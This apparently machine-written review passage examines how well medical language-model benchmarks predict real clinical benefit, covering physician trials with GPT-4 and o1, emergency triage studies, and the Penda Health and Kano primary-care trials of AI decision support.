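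Studies that compare one test with another can include more models. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 71 models by their accuracy on medical exam questions and compared this ranking with those from other medical evaluations. One comparison, covering 36 of the models, used votes from LMArena, a website where people see two models' answers and pick the better one. The rank correlation on medical questions was 0.57, which means that the exam and the votes put roughly 78% of pairs of models in the same order (chance would give 50%). With expert voters and 21 models, it was 0.44, or about 72% of pairs. For summarising clinical notes, the correlation was −0.30 across 14 models, which is weak enough to be chance and gives no evidence that the rankings agree.

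Luo and colleagues also tried a score that gives more weight to questions that separate strong models from weak ones. This raised the agreement with expert voters from 0.44 to 0.48. Exam scores therefore help predict which model writes better answers, and weighting the questions improves the prediction slightly. But voting for an answer is different from making a decision about a patient, and in Bean and colleagues' study users often answered poorly even when the model gave good answers.

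### Dividing up the gap

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) used this study's data to examine how much of the fall each step caused. They call the difference between test performance and performance in actual use the evaluation-deployment gap, and trace it to assumptions that benchmark makers leave unstated.

They divide the assumptions into two kinds. A task assumption is that the inputs and exchanges in a test match those in real use, for example that patients describe their symptoms as fully as the doctors who wrote the test. Researchers can check this by collecting real conversations and testing whether their prompts and responses follow the same distribution as those in the test. An outcome assumption is that a good test answer leads to a good decision or result, for example that patients follow correct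 advice. Researchers can't check this from conversations alone, because it depends on what people do afterwards.

Raman and colleagues write the gap as a sum:

$$R_D(f) - R_B(f) = \sum_a \Gamma_a$$

Here $f$ is the model, $R_B$ is its performance on the benchmark, $R_D$ is its performance in use, and $\Gamma_a$ (gamma) is the contribution of assumption $a$. The signs are easiest to follow if $R$ is an error rate. In naming conditions, the error rate rose from 5% for the models alone to 66% for people using them, so the contributions have to add up to 61 percentage points. To find them, Raman and colleagues dropped one assumption at a time:

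| Conditions of the test | Accuracy (%) | Contribution (points) | Kind of assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full text, one message | 95 | – | – |
| Patients' own words, one message | 83 | 12 | Task |
| Patients' own words, whole conversation | 64 | 19 | Task |
| The patient gives the final answer | 34 | 30 | Outcome |

The task assumptions account for 31 points of the gap and the outcome assumption for 30. Raman and colleagues therefore conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of it, and that closing the rest would require studies of people making decisions.

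The individual contributions depend on the order of the steps, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose the second and third rows changed places, so that doctors rather than patients chatted with the model over several messages. Doctors know which facts matter and would probably mention them in any format, so the move to a conversation might lower the score by only 4 points (an invented figure). Replacing the doctors with patients would then lower it by the other 27. The total would still be 31, but the patients' wording would look like the main problem, whereas in the published order the conversation does. Neither order is wrong. Conversation lowers scores mainly when the person leaves things out, so the two causes overlap, and there is no single correct way to divide the overlap between them.

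The total for the task assumptions stays the same only if both task steps come before the outcome step, although Raman and colleagues say it stays the same in any order. If researchers had first shown participants the model's reply to the doctors' full text and let them decide, the participants might have lost 15 points rather than 30, because they would have had clearer and more accurate advice. The task assumptions would then have accounted for the remaining 46 points.

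The split also depends on how one counts. By Bean and colleagues' figures, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, not 64%, which would make the two parts roughly 26 and 34 points. For the course of action, arguably the more important of the two questions, the whole gap was only about 12 points, from 56% to 44%, which is too small to contain contributions of 31 and 30 points. One study of ten written scenarios and three old models therefore can't establish the shares for medicine in general, and Raman and colleagues present their split as an illustration.

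Their distinction is more useful than their percentages. Benchmark makers can repair a task assumption by collecting real patients' messages and testing models on those. No improvement to the questions would have revealed the last step, where people had a correct suggestion on the screen and wrote down something else. Even that step covers only part of the outcome assumptions, because nobody in the study was ill and so nobody's health could improve or get worse. (Studies in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics come closer to that.)

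A dispute over ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer chatbot, shows that a bad test result can also rest on a false assumption about the task. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg et al., 2025) describes a study in which the chatbot sent 52% of emergency cases to less urgent care than they needed, including patients with impending respiratory failure. Critics replied that the study used an exam-style format that differs fundamentally from how consumers talk to a chatbot. If they are right, the chatbot may do better with real patients than the test suggests, or it may fail in other ways.

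### Doctors with a chatbot

A doctor knows what to tell a model and can often see when a reply is wrong, so one would expect more of a capable model's ability to carry over into the doctor's decisions. Two randomised trials led by Ethan Goh, published in 2024 and 2025, tested this with GPT-4. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores.

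In the first trial, 50 generalist physicians worked on six diagnostic cases that had never been publicly released, so that no model could have memorised them. Half had access to GPT-4 and the others had only conventional resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The second trial tested management, which means deciding what to do next for the patient. It used five cases based on real patients, with 46 physicians in each group. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 41%, compared with 34% for those without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. Mehandru and colleagues cite both trials as evidence that GPT-4 doesn't help physicians with diagnostic reasoning, but that describes only the first. In the second, the median was seven points higher for physicians with GPT-4, although the medians alone aren't enough to tell whether that difference is more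 than chance.

The two trials also differ in how far GPT-4 alone outscored doctors using it, by 16 points for diagnosis and one for management. The doctors in the diagnosis trial could have done much better by copying GPT-4's answers, but they evidently didn't. Perhaps they distrusted it, or asked it only about the parts they found difficult. Copying would have helped the doctors in the management trial less, because GPT-4 was not much better than they were.

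Later trials have changed the average effect very little. Researchers including Tretow and Feuerriegel pooled studies that compared physicians' diagnostic accuracy with and without a language model. Their first version, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025), covered 15 studies with 498 physicians and found an effect of 0.20. An update through June 2026, reported in Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), covered 42 studies and found an effect of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27).

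The effect is measured as Hedges' g, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.22 means the average physician with a model scores higher than about 59% of physicians without one, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The benefit is real but small, and most of the studies took place in simulated settings or had not yet been peer reviewed. The update also includes the older studies, so the average might not yet reflect a larger benefit from recent models.

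Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled a wider range of studies and found that clinicians working with a model did not always beat the model working alone. The three studies that measured time showed no overall saving.

### The o1 study

Brodeur and colleagues also provide the strongest evidence that models have become good at clinical reasoning itself. They tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1 model, on the cases from both of Goh's trials. Its median score was 97% on the diagnostic cases and 89% on the management cases, where GPT-4 had scored 42%. Its improvement over physicians on the diagnostic cases was not statistically significant because there were only six cases.

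o1-preview's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. These cases were public, so the model might have seen some of them in training. Its accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before the end of its training data and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the percentages imply that only 34 of the cases came later, too few to detect anything except a large drop. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to worry that having seen cases in training raises scores. It turned published case reports into multiple-choice questions, and GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on older reports but nearly ten points lower on reports from after its training.

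The part of the study closest to real work used the records of 76 randomly selected patients at an emergency department in Boston. The o1 model, rather than the preview, listed possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay, using the text in the record at the time. Two experienced physicians did the same. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and they almost never guessed correctly whether it was a person or a model. The table shows how often the model's and each physician's lists contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

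| Stage | o1 (%) | Physician 1 (%) | Physician 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Seen by the emergency physician | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients and the better physician about 42. By admission, the gap had narrowed to two patients. The model's advantage was largest when the least information was available, which is when a second opinion might be most valuable.

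This study improves on an exam in one important way. It used records that nobody had tidied up for the model, so it does not rely on the task assumption that real cases look like textbook ones. It does not test the outcome assumptions, because no doctor saw o1's lists before treating anyone. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and want trials in actual care. They also point out that emergency decisions often depend on how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where to send the patient, rather than on the diagnosis. The physicians in the comparison worked from text alone, whereas they normally see and hear the patient.

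The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The version in *Science* omits "Superhuman" from the title, which seems right given two other results in the paper. On a set of teaching cases, o1-preview showed no statistically significant advantage over physicians in including the diagnoses that a doctor can't afford to miss. In the emergency study, the two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time, so the percentages depend partly on who did the grading.

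Models have scored lower in other studies of emergency records. Mehandru and colleagues tested eight models on notes from 3,984 emergency visits. The best model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, named the exact final diagnosis 39.9% of the time, even though it is much newer than o1. Most of the difference probably comes from how the answers were graded. Mehandru's team required the precise billing code that the hospital had recorded, while Brodeur's graders accepted a list that contained something very close. Neither rule is obviously right, and a hospital that read only one of the papers would expect very different performance than if it had read only the other.

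The results on urgency agree more closely. Mehandru and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 matched the hospital's 1-to-5 urgency rating for 63% of patients. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models' ratings with those that doctors in Thessaloniki had given 39,375 patients, and the best two, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, matched 61.7%. Some of the mismatches may have been mistakes by the hospital staff, since their ratings were the answer key. But the models' record on urgency looks considerably weaker than their record on diagnosis, and Brodeur and colleagues consider urgency one of the central decisions in emergency care.

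Mehandru and colleagues also tested whether doctors could help models. They gave models the evidence in 194 cases piece by piece and asked which of several diagnoses was most likely. GPT-5.2 Thinking's final diagnosis was right in 70.1% of cases on its own, and in 88.1% when it also received a physician's explanation of each new piece of evidence. Some of those explanations nearly revealed the answer, for example by calling one diagnosis the least likely. Still, the result suggests that a model can do better with a doctor's reasoning than alone, whereas the usual trial tests only whether a model helps the doctor.

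### Following wrong advice

A doctor using a model can make mistakes by ignoring good advice or by following bad advice. The diagnosis trial strongly suggests that doctors ignored good advice, because GPT-4 alone did much better than the doctors who had access to it. The trial provides little evidence about how often doctors followed bad advice, which an average score can hide completely.

Suppose a doctor is right in 74% of cases without help, and a model gives correct advice in 90 cases out of 100. With correct advice the doctor gets 72 of those 90 cases right, or 80%. With wrong advice the doctor gets 4 of the other 10 right, or 40%. The total is 76 out of 100, so the trial reports a gain of two points. Yet in the ten cases where the model was wrong, the doctor's accuracy fell from 74% to 40%. (Only the overall 74% and 76% come from the real trial.)

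To measure how often physicians accept wrong advice, researchers have to plant errors in the advice, randomly assign which physicians receive them, and report the results for those cases separately. Goh's trials let physicians use a chatbot freely, which mixes the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. A hospital would need to know both. A model that occasionally makes serious errors might be safe to use if doctors reject most of its wrong advice, but it could be dangerous if they accept most of it, even when their average performance improves.

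Models are wrong often enough that users need to be able to reject bad suggestions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that models improved the quality of clinicians' documentation, but factual error rates remained at about 26 to 36%. The evidence on reliance is more direct for patients. In Bean and colleagues' study, two-thirds of the conditions that the models suggested to participants were wrong, and the participants' final lists were nearly as bad. Physicians should be better at rejecting wrong suggestions, but how much better needs to be measured for each use, since a physician's knowledge varies with the subject.

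### What clinicians ask

The trials would also mislead if clinicians use models for tasks the trials don't test. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, published in October 2026, describes a study of OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions. The study covered 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who submitted 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026. The tool's monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that time.

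A language model classed 51.9% of the queries as clinical decision making, mostly about treatment and management, and only 13.9% as diagnosis. The research has nearly the opposite balance. The meta-analysis with 42 studies is entirely about diagnosis, and so are most of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments. Their main evidence on management is a set of five cases. Tests of the newest models haven't changed this balance much. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and four other models 50 written emergencies to triage without a clinician.

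Raman and colleagues want researchers to check this kind of task assumption, and counting queries is an easy way to start. A benchmark maker could draw questions in the same proportions as the real queries and use the clinicians' own wording, since a query to OpenEvidence may look nothing like an exam question with a full patient history. But the counts don't show whether the answers were right or whether anyone followed them. Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, says little is known about how these tools affect patients, and the study doesn't address that.

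Clinicians also often asked about problems outside their own specialty. It makes sense to ask for help where they know least, but wrong advice is also hardest to spot there. A cardiologist asking how to treat a skin infection has less knowledge to check the answer against than the generalists in the diagnosis trial had, and to that extent is like a patient.

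## Does advice that experts rate highly improve patients' health?

Written cases have no health outcomes to measure, so researchers have to study a model's effect on patients' health in working clinics. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has hosted two large studies of the same tool. A third study took place at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. In all three, the users were health workers with about three years of training, who often see patients without a physician.

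### How AI Consult works

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool built into the electronic record where Penda's clinicians, called clinical officers, type their notes. The tool sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o along with instructions that summarise local treatment guidelines. Whenever the clinician leaves one of the main fields (complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the tool checks everything entered so far and responds in about three seconds. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert pops up when the tool detects a serious danger, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to change anything.

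Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months of 2024, but that clinicians tended to skip the tool when a case looked familiar. Njeri's patient looked familiar too. An automatic check can catch mistakes that clinicians don't suspect they are making, but it can use only what they have typed, so there would have been no alert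 if nobody had entered the boy's heart rate.

### Fewer errors on paper

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the automatic version in nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each clinic to have the tool. A panel of 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had used the tool, and rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment on five-point scales. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

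After a month of getting used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7 to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7 to 18%) in real consultations. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. These are large gains for a tool that costs a few cents per visit.

They are also ratings of records, and the raters often disagreed. Two physicians' agreement on whether the same visit contained a treatment error was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters didn't know which visits had used the tool, so their disagreement doesn't by itself favour it, but it does make it hard to say what counted as an error. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its staff co-wrote it.

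Penda also phoned patients after eight days. Of those whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 60% of patients didn't answer. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care, since those who had received an inappropriate medicine did so less often (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Presumably some patients who came for antibiotics left satisfied once they had them.

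The tool worked much better once Penda's managers pushed clinicians to respond to it. They tracked how many visits ended with an unresolved red alert. The tool also ran silently for the control group to record the alerts those clinicians would have received. At first, 35 to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so access to the alerts was making little difference. Managers then coached clinicians and told each one how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Treatment errors fell by only 4% in the first month, an estimate consistent with no effect, but the reduction later reached 13%.

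A clinician can clear a red alert, however, either by treating the patient differently or by writing a different note, and Penda ranked its staff on a measure that rewarded both. Physicians who rated the visits found treatment errors in 68% of those that ended in red and 34% of those that ended in green. This suggests that the alerts tracked real problems with care, although the physicians, like the alert system, had only the notes.

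### The randomised trial

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed patients for 14 days and measured their progress as its main outcome. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, rather than individual patients, to work with or without AI Consult, because officers who used the tool for some patients could apply what they learned to the others. This is a cluster-randomised trial, in which each officer's patients form a cluster.

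The trial counted a treatment failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Interviewers phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in, and two family physicians reviewed every reported event. This outcome reflects patients' health much more directly than a rating of a note does, although deciding whether a diagnosis was missed still takes some expert judgement.

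Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, however, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither difference was statistically significant.

This looks like a mistake, but it can easily happen when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics. Chance gave the tool to officers who saw many of the patients at some sites and few at others. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, it was 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows what this can do:

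| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4%) | 36 of 1,200 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 12 of 1,200 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 28 of 1,600 (1.75%) | 39 of 1,600 (2.4%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients treated with it attended the clinic where failures were already common. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion. The trial's model also adjusts for differences between officers, so that one officer with many patients and many failures doesn't dominate the result.

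The adjusted ratio, which was the trial's main analysis, is therefore the better estimate. It is still fragile, because it rests on 196 failures, and eight fewer failures among the tool's patients would have made the raw rates equal. Agweyu and colleagues add that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker support than it sounds, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average and so the estimates tend to agree.

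News reports gave only one of the two conflicting results. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the rates as 2.2% and 2.0%. People who saw only the first report would get a different idea of which group had done better than people who saw only the second.

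The trial's estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large reduction or increase in failures is therefore unlikely, at least in clinics like these.

The trial provides little evidence about rare harms. Seventeen control patients and 14 patients in the tool's group died or went into hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The paper's summary calls the assistance "safe", but its discussion is more reliable, acknowledging that the trial was too small to detect rare severe events and that the lack of a difference is not evidence of equal safety.

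### Better notes, ignored alerts

The experts liked the notes, as in the first study. The trial's panel of six physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), the treatment plan (1.71) and the completeness of the note (1.68). According to the University of Birmingham, the reviewers didn't know which clinicians had used AI. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the reviewers may have been rating some text written by GPT-4o.

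The trial also tracked several decisions that ought to improve if care improves, and these hardly moved. Among feverish patients, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults concerned, compared with 5.5% for the others. Both differences could be chance, and the antibiotic comparison covers only about 300 patients. Still, anyone who had seen only the ratings would have expected some improvement here. (Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents that the model cost.)

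One reason for the weak effect on patients may be that officers often didn't do what the tool advised. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts, the kind that the tool reserves for serious problems:

| Question | Result (of 1,000 alerts) |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 494, mostly 424, neutral 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 31, unsafe and inappropriate 11 |
| Did the officer follow it? | Fully 195, partly 573, not at all 232 |
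| Was the officer's response justified? | Yes 284, no 716 |

The advice was good about 92% of the time, but officers followed it fully less than 20% of the time. The panel thought most of the officers' responses were unjustified. Officers may have had unrecorded reasons, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test, but it's hard to believe these explain most of the 716.

The 11 unsafe alerts also matter because a clinician who learned to follow every alert would follow unsafe ones too. Penda's clinics record over 1,000 visits a day. If a third of those visits produced a red alert, roughly the share at the end of the first study, and 1.1% of those alerts were unsafe, there would be about four unsafe red alerts a day.

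The trial added no incentives to act on the alerts. The first study had coaches and rankings, which may be why it found a clear change in what clinicians did. The trial would be worth repeating with similar coaching, because the result so far covers only clinicians who used the tool as they pleased, though most clinics would also use it that way.

### Four judgements of the same plans

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading a record is a good way to judge care, using 660 visits in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker interviewed the patient and wrote a plan listing the likely diagnosis, the tests to order and the drugs to give. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. This produced two plans for each patient, one without the model's help and one with it.

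A physician at the clinic then examined the patient from scratch and provided the treatment, without using either of the health worker's plans. Usually that evening or the next day, the physician rated both plans without knowing which was which. Until late February 2025, a software error always showed physicians the unassisted plan first, so the ratings come only from the 491 visits after that, about 450 of which entered the analysis. The team also offered patients laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, and asked university physicians to review the plans for 59 patients from the written notes.

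The study therefore can't show whether anyone's health improved. What it can show is whether the model improved the plans, as judged by people and tests with different information:

| How the plan was judged | Problem counted | Number judged | Without the model (%) | Change with the model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University physicians reading notes | Any error | 59 patients | 63.4 | −15.8 |
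| Physicians who saw the patient, same 59 | Any error | 59 patients | 93.2 | −3.6 |
| Physicians who saw the patient, all ratings | Any error | 450 patients | 64.2 | −0.9 |
| Comparison with the physician's own plan | A drug on the physician's plan is missing | 660 patients | 65.6 | −1.4 |
| Laboratory tests | Wrong treatment for one of the three conditions | 1,416 patient-test pairs | 7.4 | −0.4 |

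Only the first change is clearly larger than chance would produce. After reading the model's comments, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, but physicians who had met the patients found errors almost as often as before. They found missing medicines and missing care instructions less often, by two or three points each, and useless tests slightly more often.

In some of those revisions, health workers using the model dropped 30 malaria tests that, according to the laboratory results, would have come back negative. This saved money without harming the patients. They added 27 tests for anaemia, of which one was positive, and 15 for urinary infection, also with one positive. About 11% of the patients screened for anaemia had it, so testing 27 of them at random would have found about three cases. Finding only one could be bad luck, but it gives no evidence that the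 model identified patients who were more likely to have anaemia.

A health worker also deleted one malaria test that would have been positive, but kept the drug. The model's advice was to confirm that the test was positive before starting treatment.

A fair criticism of the ratings and the direct comparison of plans is that the on-site physicians graded plans by how far they departed from their own, so any advice better than the physician's would count as an error. The laboratory tests don't depend on the physicians' plans, and they showed no improvement in treatment either. However, they cover only three conditions, and the study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon.

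### How a record can improve when care doesn't

Highly rated advice can fail to help a patient if the clinician misses something. Suppose a health worker sees the breathless 79-year-old from the first section, notes a cough and a slight fever, and suspects pneumonia, but never looks at her swollen ankles, which point to heart failure. The model's advice is based only on the note, so it also favors pneumonia and recommends an antibiotic, a chest X-ray and a return visit. A reviewer who doesn't know about the ankles either would probably rate the revised note higher because it is more thorough.

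Abaluck and colleagues tested how much missing information matters by giving the model the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's. Its advice on laboratory tests moved closer to what the physician did. But the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's, so missing information was only part of the problem.

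It can't fully explain why the two groups of physicians disagreed, either. The university reviewers had the on-site physician's notes and all the test results, so they would have read about the swollen ankles if the physician had written them down. When Abaluck and colleagues reviewed the 59 cases by hand, the disagreement seemed to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to treat the condition, which the university reviewers saw as a large benefit and the on-site physicians saw as a small one.

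Either group could be right. The university reviewers had more training and may have thought harder about the risk of a stroke ten years later. The on-site physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted that someone who came in with a bad stomach would take blood pressure tablets for life. Reviewers who rate the note assume that the patient will follow the plan, one of the outcome assumptions Raman and colleagues describe.

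A note can also improve because the clinician writes more. By the end of the first Penda study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The largest reduction in errors, 32%, was in the history, where a missing detail counts as an error. A reader can't tell from the note whether the clinician asked the patient more questions or just wrote down more of the answers.

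Korom and colleagues also had two other OpenAI models rate the records. Treatment errors fell by 19% and 22% by these models' ratings, compared with 13% by the physicians' ratings. They suggest that the difference may reflect Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. Clinicians had been revising their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model, and similar models then graded those notes.

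Expert ratings still have some use. A clinic with no record of a patient's allergies will eventually harm someone, and better notes help whoever sees the patient next. But a rating of a note is only a proxy for the patient's health, and in the trial the ratings improved markedly while patients' results didn't clearly change.

### Do health workers filter out bad advice?

Developers often defend these tools by saying that a person makes the final decision. In Kano, the model made 3.8 suggestions for change per patient. By comparison with the physician's plan, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. (Another model, GPT-5, did this sorting.)

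Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions. Based on the published averages, they accepted 37% of those that brought them closer to agreeing with the physician and 34% of those that took them further away. They were therefore hardly selective about which suggestions they accepted, even though the team had trained them to treat the advice as possibly wrong. The patients in Bean and colleagues' study were about as bad at picking the correct suggestions from a chatbot's list.

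The health workers, however, said that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they reported an error in only 0.5%. The extra paperwork required to report an error may partly explain the low rate, since more than half of them said at the end of the study that the model sometimes made errors. Penda's clinicians were just as enthusiastic, giving a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the answers they rated from the 2024 version. A clinic that relied on its staff's opinions would have kept both tools.

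Penda's officers in Nairobi often ignored red alerts that were nearly always sound. The Kano health workers accepted good and bad suggestions at almost the same rate, and their model's suggestions were right little more than half the time. Telling staff to trust the tool more would probably have helped in Nairobi, but in Kano it would have led them to accept nearly as much additional bad advice as good.

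### Would other staff, newer models or a longer trial change the result?

The users in these studies weren't physicians, so the benefit could be larger or smaller than it would be for physicians. Health workers with three years of training have more to gain from advice, and the physicians in Kano found errors in 64% of the unassisted plans. But these workers may also be worse at recognising bad advice. A hospital physician would probably reject more of it, but would also make fewer mistakes for the model to correct. The results from Nairobi and Kano therefore don't establish what would happen in hospitals. Penda may also be an unusually difficult place to show a benefit, because it already audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback.

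The age of the models is a better objection. AI Consult used GPT-4o, and newer models have done far better on written cases. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a benchmark for their time rather than a fixed estimate. A newer model might well have made fewer useless suggestions in Kano. It would have had less room to improve the alerts in Nairobi, where the panel approved of 92% of the red ones and the officers often didn't act on them. It might have helped in the cases where no alert appeared, but the trial doesn't show how many of those there were. Speed also matters, and Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because late advice arrives after the clinician has told the patient what to do.

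Bad outcomes are also rare, since most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but an effect that large was always unlikely. Even if every failure had come from a treatment error, and the tool prevented harmful errors as often as harmless ones, the 13% reduction in treatment errors in the first study would have lowered failures only from about 20 per 1,000 patients to 17 or 18. The trial's result is compatible with a reduction of that size. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

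So the first study may have been right about the errors even though the second found no clear benefit for patients. The tool may have a small benefit, but nobody has demonstrated one. A clinic deciding whether to buy it would have to weigh that possible benefit against harms that the trial was too small to rule out.

Fourteen days is also too short to show long-term benefits. The boy with the heart defect might benefit for the rest of his life, and treating high blood pressure mostly prevents strokes and heart attacks years later. But officers with the tool didn't diagnose or treat high blood pressure more often than those without it, so any long-term benefit would have to come from other changes in care.

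The control group also wasn't new to AI. Clinicians across Penda could use the older version in 2024, and the automatic version had been running for half the clinicians until four days before the trial began. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool became less likely to trigger a red alert, which suggests that they were learning from it. If some of them later joined the control group, the trial would have compared clinicians using the tool with a group that included people who remembered its advice. Its effect in a clinic that has never had such a tool could therefore be larger than the trial measured.

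### When clinicians stop asking

A clinical tool can't help patients if clinicians don't use it, however good its answers are. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) reports a four-week study of SHAKED, a tool built on several language models, in the emergency department of a major hospital. Yesil (2026) summarises the figures in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the tool. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled answers appropriate, but the share of clinicians using the tool fell from 68% to 30%. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

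Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a physician would open the tool by 28%. If 60% of physicians used it at the start of a shift, about 17% would use it six hours later. Any benefit would therefore go mostly to patients who arrive early in a shift. Tired physicians near the end of a shift may most need a second opinion, but they would be the least likely to ask the tool for one.

Fatigue can explain why use dropped within a shift. Yesil also blames it for the fall over the four weeks, but shifts presumably weren't longer in week four than in week one. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or physicians decided that the answers weren't worth the time. They were more likely to use the tool when they needed a radiology consultation, which suggests that they had worked out where it was useful.

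Use doesn't always fall. It rose steadily in 2024 at Penda, where managers and enthusiastic colleagues encouraged it. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* reports high use in four newborn units in rural Kenya, where the tool came with human coaching and could work without a reliable internet connection. Testing a model's answers would not reveal any of these differences.

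Hospitals can also look at which answers clinicians reject. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot built into the patient records of an American academic hospital. Users could rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Between September 2025 and April 2026, they had 74,729 exchanges with the chatbot and rated 1,196 (1.6%). In the later months, about 39% of the ratings analysed were rejections, compared with near-unanimous approval at Penda.

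The researchers then tried to predict rejections before the chatbot had answered. Using only the question, they gave a rejected answer a higher predicted risk than an accepted one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the user's profession, the department and the model that would answer raised this to 72%. Rejection therefore depended partly on who asked the question, which a benchmark that gives every answer a single score doesn't measure.

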